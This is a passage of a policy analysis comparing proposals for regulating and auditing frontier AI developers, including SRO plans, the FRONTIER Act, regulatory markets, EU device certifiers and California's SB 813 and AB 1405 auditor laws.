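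For open-weight models, the supervising agency would keep a registry and test the models at public expense. A company that ran a registered model would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not altered the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. If a model failed, someone who wanted to use it could propose a fix and pay for another test. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get a banned model. He is content to reach business users, who he says account for most of the use and much of the risk. But the people most likely to misuse a model deliberately are the least likely to use a cloud provider that checks a registry.

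### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write the rules, rather than an SRO. Private organizations licensed by the government would check the developers. The bill calls them independent verification organizations, the name California uses for its auditors, but it would require the largest developers to hire one. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill grew out of a 269-page draft the two released in June.

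The duties increase with the size of the company, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A company that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
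- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over those three years must also retain a licensed verifier, which can see its unredacted records at any time.

If Halden had earned $300 million and spent $2 billion, it would need the annual audit but not the verifier.

The verifier has a harder job than the auditor because it must judge whether the company's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. There is no agreed method for that calculation, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite answers about the same model. However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives verifiers a reason to be strict. If a model that a verifier has passed turns out to fall short, the Under Secretary must revoke the verifier's license unless the verifier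 shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models, whereas the supervising agency in Thomas's proposal could change the threshold itself.

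A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

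These orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit looks like a response to the events of June, but it might not have prevented them, because a department that imposed export controls could claim to be acting on other grounds, such as keeping technology away from foreign rivals.

### Rival designs from companies and Congress

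OpenAI wants a government agency, CAISI, to do the testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, proposes making CAISI permanent, funding it and letting it hire more quickly and pay more. Once CAISI had enough capacity, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would also certify private assessors to review the largest developers periodically. OpenAI particularly wants them to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

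OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised Hassabis's plan. Hassabis's plan and the bill would each give someone the power to stop a release, but OpenAI's blueprint would deny CAISI that power. Praising several plans commits a company to little while none of them is law, so these endorsements are weak evidence of which one OpenAI would accept.

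Anthropic's position is also unclear. In July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill, which provides for registered outside evaluators, is milder because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a release.

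Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools," pointing to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Her objection applies most strongly to Google's early audits, which are not backed by penalties. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses it with fines and emergency orders.

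Others would keep the testing inside the government. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. On November 10, he and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine the models, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing them. As in OpenAI's plan, a developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Of these bills and drafts, this one gives private bodies the smallest role in checking models before release.

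Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would also rely on public officials, but it would require a federal charter covering the whole company. Withdrawing a charter is a stronger threat than holding back a model, but it is harder to carry out because the government would be closing a business that many others may depend on.

### The White House Accord

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, each of the six signatories monitors its own models and arranges its own checks on that monitoring, by an internal team, outside auditors and an independent board committee. That is the main reason the Accord is not an SRO. It creates no organization that could write common rules, and a company that leaves loses nothing comparable to a broker's right to trade. Each signatory can decide what its auditors examine, so two companies could both comply while holding their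 models to very different standards. The Accord therefore does little about the competition that worried Thomas. The board committee may be independent of the company's managers, but it belongs to the company, whereas FINRA's decisions can be appealed to the SEC and then to the courts.

The Accord may still be useful, because companies used to outside auditors would find it easier to accept compulsory audits later. Utilities similarly had long followed NERC's voluntary standards before they became law, though those standards did not prevent the 2003 blackout.

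### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the Congress that meets in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump can still veto bills they pass. The FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them, and would then need to be reintroduced.

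In September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December. After the elections Trahan began rewriting the bill, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The biggest change concerns state law. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as risk reporting and outside audits, and its drafters had the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind. The outline Trahan released on November 19 would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not published the full text by the end of the month. Politico also reported that the new version would expand incident reporting and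 add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

The change could reduce industry support for the bill. OpenAI has asked Congress for a single national framework that overrides state frontier safety laws, and the rewritten bill would no longer provide one. The new version does less damage than the original clause to California's SB 813, though the original might not have applied to SB 813 anyway because it does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

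The FINRA-style plans have made less progress. None of the bills described here would set up an SRO. The draft executive order for one has stalled, and Bessent himself has warned about regulatory capture. Thomas thinks legislation is essential, because only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Until Congress acts, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over industry for national defense, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The developers could write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could limit its AI purchases to companies that followed them.

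## Private regulators that compete for clients under a government license

A FINRA-style body would leave developers no choice of regulator. Under Hadfield and Clark's "regulatory markets," regulation would also be compulsory, but each company could choose among several licensed regulators. The two first circulated the idea in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI, and their argument began with the gap between private and public spending. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) compares the $16.5 billion that Google's parent company spent on research and development in 2017 with the roughly $6 billion that the National Science Foundation, a major public funder of American computer science, spent on everything. They wanted to give private investors a reason to fund better ways of checking AI. For example, a safety team could leave an AI company, prove to governments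 that its methods worked, and sell them to the whole industry.

### What the regulators would compete on

A licensed private regulator can write requirements for its clients, monitor their compliance and fine them, because the clients have signed a contract and the government has authorized the regulator to act. But clients can also leave for another licensed regulator, so each regulator has a reason to keep its fees low and interfere as little as possible.

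Clark and Hadfield's main example is the software that commercial drones use to recognize what they see. An attacker can fool it with tiny changes to an image. One defense is to train the software on many altered images, but this is expensive and can make the drone worse at its job. A regulator that found a cheaper way to make drones equally hard to fool would win clients.

A regulator could also win clients by going easy on them. Licensing is supposed to prevent this, because a regulator can lose its license if its clients miss the government's target. Competition would then reward only cheaper or less intrusive ways of meeting that target.

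This model works only if companies have several regulators to choose from and can switch easily. Governments could limit each regulator's market share and make it hand over a client's test results when the client leaves. Hadfield and Clark also expect regulators to work across borders. Countries would not have to agree on common rules. Each would license the regulators whose methods it trusted, and a company could pick one licensed everywhere it wanted to sell.

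Frontier AI fits these conditions badly. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies cannot support a competitive market of regulators, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. They also argue that a government could more easily watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies. With only a handful of frontier developers, there might be as many regulators as companies, which would save the government no work.

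### What the government would have to measure

A regulator under pressure to cut costs will spend less on whatever the government does not check. The license therefore protects only the standards that the government can measure, and the government has to measure them separately for each regulator. Hadfield and Clark suggest tracking accident rates among the self-driving cars that each regulator oversees. For banks, the government could audit random samples of transactions from a regulator's clients to see how much money laundering got through.

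Even then, a regulator whose clients' cars drove mostly on icy roads would look worse than one whose clients operated in Arizona. The government would need enough expertise to distinguish the effects of the regulator's work from those of its clients' circumstances. Hadfield and Clark accept that it would still have to hire technical staff and pay for oversight. They cite as a warning the credit rating agencies, which competed for business before 2008 while the government did little to check their accuracy.

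### A game between regulators and developers

Even if the government can measure quality, at least after the fact, it still has to decide how to reward it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied this in *Both Eyes Open* using evolutionary game theory, a kind of mathematical model in which players tend to copy others who are doing better.

The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. The government sets the regulators' rewards but is not a player. Each regulator moves first, choosing whether to invest in good staff and tools. Investing lowers its payoff by 1 unit and lets it catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time. Without the investment, it catches none.

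The companies see what the regulator has chosen and then race in pairs to bring a new AI system to market. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its regulator is good. In the main example, an unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60 percent chance of a disaster that destroys its winnings. An unsafe company that the regulator catches has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

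With the paper's numbers, two safe companies can each expect about 49 units, and two unsafe ones about 30 each. But with a weak regulator, a safe company that races an unsafe one loses and is left with only the cost of its precautions, so companies tend to become unsafe. With a good regulator, the safe company can expect about 39 units in the same race, because the regulator will often slow its rival down. Companies then gain by being safe, and the outcome depends on whether regulators find it worthwhile to be good.

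Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying private regulators. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator fails to catch an unsafe company. The table shows what a regulator earns under each scheme when the payment is 1.2 units.

| How companies behave | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: weak regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: weak regulator |
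|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows that a good regulator loses 1 unit under the bounty, while a weak one breaks even. The good regulator deters companies from misbehaving, so it never catches anyone and never gets paid. A bigger bounty would not help, because there would still be nobody to catch. Under the vigilant scheme, the good regulator keeps its payment and ends up 0.2 units ahead, while the weak one has to return the money. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being good, which is 1 unit here.

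The main result is that with bounties, regulators stop investing and companies behave as if there were no regulation. With vigilant payments, many regulators invest, and unsafe behavior falls but does not disappear. Once companies are reliably safe, a weak regulator earns more than a good one (top row), so regulators become complacent and some companies go back to cutting corners.

A government could accidentally create a bounty for violations if it ranked regulators by how many they reported and the ranking brought them future work. Good regulators whose clients behaved well would then look useless. Bounties also give regulators a reason to exaggerate or invent violations.

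The model assumes that the government finds out about every unsafe company that a regulator missed. If the government discovered only half of the misses, a weak regulator would keep its payment half the time, and the payment would have to rise above 2 units before investing was worthwhile. With a payment of 1.2 units, the government would need to discover more than 83 percent of the misses. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs a government able to monitor AI companies independently.

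The model also pairs companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. Bova and colleagues expect that companies might pay more to regulators that judge them favorably, but the model includes this only as part of the fixed cost of being good, and it leaves out collusion. It therefore supports a claim about how to pay regulators but cannot show whether competition for clients would lower standards.

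Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government agency that regulates companies directly and is just as good at catching unsafe behavior. The agency deterred more unsafe behavior, but it also slowed companies down when the risk was low enough that speed was worth more than safety. They prefer the market for this reason, since private regulators stop investing where deterrence does not work.

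Their basic measure of social welfare, however, counts only the companies' gains and losses. By that measure, with a speed advantage of 1.5, safety is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is above about a third. Few people would accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe to get a product sooner. When Bova and colleagues added large harms to outsiders, overregulation stopped being an important concern. This weakens the case for choosing a market of private regulators over a government agency to handle catastrophic risks, unless private regulators are better at detecting those risks, as Hadfield and Clark believe.

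### Dean Ball's voluntary version

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also wants several private bodies to compete under government license, but he would let developers choose whether to join. A private body would check that a developer met a heightened standard of care, and in return the developer would get some protection from lawsuits over what its users do. Ball describes this as a system that competes with the status quo, since developers could instead stay under ordinary law. He was then a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom and at the Mercatus Center, a research center that favors free markets.

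Ball also gives the government a smaller part in setting goals than Hadfield and Clark do, who want elected governments to decide what regulation must achieve. He compares his task to writing a constitution, which sets out how people will solve problems without fixing the answers in advance. He takes no position on which approach to safety is best and wants private bodies to try different ones. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, describes few limits on how these bodies would work beyond government oversight and periodic license reviews.

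Ball proposes regulating companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and rules based on the computing power used in training missed some of the first "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to later training. A private body would examine everything a developer builds, including models used only inside the company, as well as its research practices and security. It could also pass safety information between developers, who might violate antitrust law by sharing it directly.

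Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But because joining is voluntary, a private body can be only as strict as developers will tolerate in exchange for the legal protection. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a company that dislikes strict regulation can change regulators, but it must have one.

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht shares Ball's preference for markets but sees limits to his plan if AI becomes transformative or governments start treating it as a security matter. Ball intends the plan for the transition to advanced AI and expects that something else may have to replace it.

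In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the government check models itself at first and hand over that work gradually, only if a healthy market of private assessors develops. The government would approve the assessors and keep the power to act when they failed. This avoids relying on a market before one exists, but Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies are good at inventing the tools they would need to check models in the meantime.

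### Lawyers in England and Wales

Legal services in England and Wales come close to a working example. Solicitors and barristers used to regulate themselves. In 2001 the UK's competition authority criticized the professions' rules, which it said were run "by producers largely on behalf of producers." The Legal Services Act of 2007 created a Legal Services Board, which approves and oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, had to put its regulatory work into a separate organization, the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

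When Clark and Hadfield described the system, it had nine approved regulators. Anyone doing certain kinds of legal work, such as representing clients in the higher courts, needed a license from one of them and had to pay its fees. The Act also allowed new kinds of legal business, including firms in which solicitors work with people from other professions. New business models and providers took about a third of the market within three to six years, and customers were more satisfied with them.

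The regulators hardly competed. Each was tied to a professional title, and a solicitor who wanted a different regulator might have to retrain for another profession. Firms could move more easily, but most of the alternatives were new. The regulators mostly carried on as they had before 2007, and Clark and Hadfield found little innovation in their methods. They blame the system's design, which made existing professional bodies into regulators but did not make switching between them practical.

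The English system is therefore weak evidence for or against regulatory markets, because lawyers gained new competitors but their regulators did not. It does show the limits of supervising regulators. In 2023 the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed with more than £60 million of its clients' money missing. The Legal Services Board identified the regulator's failure only after the money was gone, through a review it commissioned, which found that the Solicitors Regulation Authority had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently.

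### Breast implants and Europe's notified bodies

Medical device regulators in the European Union compete for clients. A "notified body" has to certify most devices that carry more than minimal risk before the manufacturer can sell them. National authorities designate these organizations, most of which are private companies. The manufacturer pays the fee and can choose a notified body in any member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. There were about 80 notified bodies in the early 2010s.

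Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland as its certifier, and TÜV approved PIP's quality system (its procedures for making implants properly). PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then at least 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

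In 2013, a French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or check business records, but had to investigate if they saw signs of a problem. A French appeal court still found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

Competition may have had little to do with the PIP case. TÜV Rheinland was a large, established company, and nothing suggests that PIP picked it for being lax. But no notified body had a commercial reason to inspect its clients more thoroughly than the rules required. A better test of competition came in 2012, when reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented hip implant with dangerous design flaws. They found a notified body in Slovakia willing to certify it. A manufacturer needed certification from only one notified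 body, so the most lenient one could set the standard for the whole EU.

The EU tightened its rules in 2013 and replaced them with a stricter regulation that took effect in 2021. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now help assess a notified body before its own country can designate it. Notified bodies must make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. They must also tell one another when a manufacturer withdraws an application before a decision, which makes it harder for manufacturers to shop quietly for a lenient notified body.

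The system lost much of its capacity as a result. Only about 20 bodies had qualified when the regulation took effect, and manufacturers faced long waits for certificates. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. A government that licenses AI regulators would face the same trade-off. If it sets strict requirements, companies may have almost no regulators to choose from, and revoking a license becomes difficult because the clients have no other regulator to use.

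Clark and Hadfield prefer another device program, the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept one audit from a private auditor the manufacturer chooses. Officials sometimes accompany the auditors to check their work. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Manufacturers clearly liked having one audit instead of several, but that does not show that the audits caught more problems. Clark and Hadfield said it was too early to judge.

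### Setting targets for a catastrophe that has not happened

A government can set a limit on car accidents because they happen often enough to count. Suppose it instead required that a frontier model cause no more than one catastrophe per 1,000 years of use. To be 95 percent confident from the record alone that models met this target, the government would need about 3,000 years of use without a catastrophe. With 20 models on the market, that would take 150 years, and comparing one regulator's clients with another's would take even longer.

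Hadfield and Clark propose relying on expert judgment for this kind of risk. In their example, private firms would test whether people could use a model to help make a biological weapon. The government would license a testing firm if a panel of experts agreed that its methods warranted "high confidence" that the model was not vulnerable to such misuse. The panel would decide what "high confidence" meant and revise its view as it learned more. Hadfield and Clark hope specific measurements will develop over time.

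This is a sensible way to start, but it gives up much of what made the original scheme attractive. The government would judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, and it would need experts who understood those methods about as well as the regulators did. If the panel could not tell how thorough a test was, regulators would have a reason to offer cheaper, less thorough ones.

Governments can set numerical targets for how a model behaves in tests. According to Hadfield and Clark, a Chinese standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of test questions that it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of those that it should. Such targets are easy to check, but for catastrophic risks, the 5 percent that a model gets wrong could matter more than the rest. Developers could also train a model to pass if they knew the questions.

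A more promising target is how often a regulator catches problems that the government already knows about. Officials could give each regulator a model with a hidden flaw, such as a safeguard that fails when a user phrases a request in a certain way, and record which regulators find it. Clark and Hadfield suggest a similar test for drones, in which officials would attack the software to test a regulator's procedures. This would measure detection directly, without waiting for a disaster. The test would work only if regulators couldn't tell the planted models from real ones, which would be hard to ensure with so few frontier developers, and it would cover only dangers that officials had thought of. Bova and colleagues also want governments to track detection rates, but they doubt that a government would find out in time to change course if its market wasn't working.

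## California's law on independent AI verification organizations

California's SB 813 was originally close to Dean Ball's voluntary plan. State-licensed private bodies would certify AI models, and developers of certified models would get protection from lawsuits. The act that Governor Newsom signed a year and a half later includes neither the certificates nor the protection from lawsuits. It lets the state recognize AI auditors but doesn't require developers to use them.

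Sen. Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. On March 26 he replaced it with an AI bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025). Fathom, the nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, which in Sacramento means promoting it as an outside group. Fathom considered itself one of the few organizations qualified to do the certifying.

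The bill first called the private bodies multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) and later renamed them independent verification organizations (IVOs).

| | March 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 | Signed, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Attorney General | New state commission | State agency, using the commission's criteria | Government Operations Agency |
| What the private body does | Certifies developers under its own plan | Certifies models and applications under its own plan | Audits against standards that the commission writes | Audits controls that state law requires, with methods it proposes |
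| What the state can do to it | End its designation after three years or revoke it earlier, but not alter its plan | Accept or reject its plan, and collect annual reports | Rewrite the standards, and suspend or end its registration | Suspend or end its designation, and collect annual reports |

### Certifiers with their own rules

Under the March 2025 text, an applicant would have to send the Attorney General a plan covering ten topics, including how it would audit developers, how it would deal with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and when an updated model would need a new certificate. The Attorney General would judge the plan, the applicant's staff and its independence from the AI industry. An MRO that passed could certify developers for three years and then reapply.

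The Attorney General could not modify a plan, so the state could accept or reject an MRO's rules but had no say in their content. FERC has more control over NERC because it can send a standard back or order a new one.

The Attorney General could revoke a designation on five grounds: a materially misleading plan, systematic failure to follow it, a loss of independence, obsolete methods, or significant harm from a model the MRO had certified. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2025) noted that the bill gave the Attorney General few ways to learn of these problems. The office would mostly depend on the MRO's annual report and the MRO's audit of its own independence.

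Consumer groups and business groups both opposed the bill, for nearly opposite reasons. The Consumer Attorneys of California, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity all objected to the liability shield. The last three also thought the bill gave public authority to private bodies on vague terms. They pointed out that an MRO could mislead the state or depart from its plan and keep its designation, as long as the lapses were not "material" or "systematic." They also read the bill as requiring the Attorney General to designate at least one applicant even if all were unfit.

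The California Chamber of Commerce thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical knowledge to choose MROs. It wanted definitions of terms such as "heightened care" and complained that the bill kept industry out of the MROs. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Fathom and 21 individuals supported the bill. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate it.

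McNerney agreed to several amendments at the Judiciary Committee's hearing on April 29, 2025. MROs would certify particular models and applications instead of whole companies, the reverse of what Ball recommends. The amendments kept the ban on altering plans, but the Attorney General would set baseline requirements for every plan in advance. The Attorney General would also write conflict-of-interest rules requiring MROs to report on their directors, donors and certification revenue. The amendments also replaced the original legal protection with a weaker one. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0.

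### The commission that came and went

The January 5, 2026 version moved the power to designate IVOs from the Attorney General to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. IVOs would still certify models under their own plans and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. According to the Senate's floor analysis (2026), an IVO could also adopt regulations, which would have made it a private rule-maker in the full sense. GovBuddy's summary of a draft that included the commission gives that power to the commission instead. This seems more likely, because the floor analysis mentions the power in a single line and doesn't explain it.

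The floor analysis no longer lists any protection from lawsuits among the bill's provisions. TechNet, still opposed, now complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives." The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed the bill. Fathom compared IVOs to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

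In June, McNerney moved the job of writing standards from the private bodies to a seven-member commission. The commission would write minimum compliance standards to test whether a model met state law, and advanced safety standards to identify models that went well beyond it. An IVO would be an auditor qualified to apply the advanced standards, or a "super-auditor" in the words of the Assembly privacy committee's analysis (2026).

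This version attracted different supporters. The Assembly committee's analysis lists none of the consumer groups that had fought the 2025 bill as opponents, and it lists Oakland Privacy, Children Now and Mothers Against Media Addiction as supporters. The most likely reason is that the bill no longer included the liability shield, which the consumer groups had attacked hardest. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, liked that the state would set the outcomes and private experts would verify them, which is roughly how Hadfield and Clark divide the work.

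The Chamber of Commerce remained opposed unless legislators amended the bill. It argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transportation and everything else that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission's standards would go through the public comment and court review that apply to ordinary regulations. TechNet warned of a patchwork of state laws, since Ohio and Connecticut were considering their own versions of the bill.

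The private bodies lost the job of writing standards in June, and late amendments that BSA welcomed took it away from the state too. By then, the bill burdened almost nobody. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly approved the amended bill 67 to 6 and no senator voted against it.

Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the lists of supporters and opponents from April 2025, January 2026 or July 2026. But the Assembly committee's staff quoted a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for models above a certain size. SB 813 therefore requires less of Anthropic than Amodei had publicly called for.

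### Becoming an IVO

SB 813 as signed lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) to audit AI developers, but it does not let IVOs make the rules. Before any organization can apply, the Government Operations Agency, which houses the state's technology department, must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for removing an IVO. The agency must consider existing standards, convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature. Developers will therefore advise the state on who is qualified to audit them, but the agency will make the decision.

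An applicant then submits its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency verify its claims. The agency must consider at least four things:

- whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable ways to measure them
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest, including over its fees
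- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses, with no reliance on them for its operations or management

The act does not define "enough" expertise, so the agency could designate a few well-equipped laboratories or many consulting firms. How strict the law is will depend mainly on criteria that nobody has written yet.

The agency can suspend or remove an IVO. Its procedures must account for failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the organization's integrity, objectivity or competence. The law omits the 2025 bill's grounds about obsolete methods and harm from a certified model, as well as its three-year term. Under the 2025 bill, an MRO whose tests had fallen behind would have had to defend them when it reapplied, but an IVO keeps its designation until the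 agency acts. The agency must review its criteria regularly, but the review helps only if the agency also applies the revised criteria to IVOs it has already approved.

Each IVO also sends the agency and the Legislature an annual report, beginning at least 12 months after designation. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods and describes changes to its governance, funding or application. The IVO may black out trade secrets or sensitive security information if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years. The report doesn't have to include the results of the IVO's assessments. The MROs proposed in 2025 would have had to report much more, including the combined results of their assessments, the fixes they had prescribed and whether developers had made them.

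The last section of the act leaves audits optional for anyone developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. It also provides that failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. The agency must post a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

The agency designates an IVO for its skill in assessing the risks of AI, but the IVO audits only a company's controls for complying with state law. An IVO could therefore confirm that Halden had followed its safety framework without judging whether the framework was any good. Google's plan has the same weakness. Halden could pay for a tougher assessment, but nothing in the law encourages it to.

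### The auditor registry

AB 1405 is the mandatory law of the two, though its requirements apply to auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct this kind of audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two tiers, with registration as the minimum requirement and IVO status as an optional credential above it.

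To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, the California laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words, and a written procedure that names the standards it applies. AB 1405 requires no exam or minimum qualification to register. But the auditor must assign people who together have the skills for each audit, and the agency may add professional standards later.

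The rules for conducting an audit are stricter. The auditor must write a report that covers the results, ways to fix any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The report must also list what the auditor could not examine, including gaps in its access to the company's systems. That requirement could be useful because the report would record a developer's refusal to show its auditor an internal model. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

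An auditor cannot accept an audit if a financial or business relationship would impair its judgment, and it cannot audit its own earlier work. It also cannot assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from going to work for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bans seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could join the company as soon as the audit ends.

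Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and auditors may not stop employees from reporting or punish them for it. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead, and the state accountancy board investigates them. In 2025 the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the program, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees may not exceed the cost of running the program.

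This system is elaborate for a service that no California developer has to buy. The Assembly committee's analysis explains why it was proposed. Drafts of several earlier California bills included audit requirements, but none of those requirements had become law by July 2026. A draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General. Industry groups, including TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce, had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no common standards and no way to hold auditors accountable. SB 813 and AB 1405 begin to address that objection, so opponents of a future audit requirement will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do the audits.

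### Illinois requires the audit

Illinois took the opposite approach in SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026 with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, as in California, and also to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year.

The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs. Its report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can read the reports, and the developer must publish a summary. The California laws lack these provisions, and an audit under them can remain private between a company and its auditor.

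However, SB 315, as the Assembly committee's staff describe it, leaves the choice of auditor open. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," which barely exist for AI safety. Illinois thus requires audits but has no vetting comparable to California's, while California doesn't require anyone to hire the auditors it vets. The two systems could work together, because a large developer that needs an audit for Illinois might choose an IVO for the credential. SB 813 also directs the agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, as far as practicable. If Halden's revenue were $300 million, it would fall below the Illinois threshold and need no audit in either state.

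### The executive order and what followed

On September 18, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an order to speed them up. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to finish the IVO rules, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires. The agency must have the auditor registry running by December 1, 2027 instead of the start of 2029. The order does not move up AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors, so registration will be optional for about the registry's first year.

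The order also told the agency to study four changes to state law by November 16:

- making large developers place IVOs inside their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations
- having the safety documents that developers file with the state independently verified against standards an IVO considers adequate
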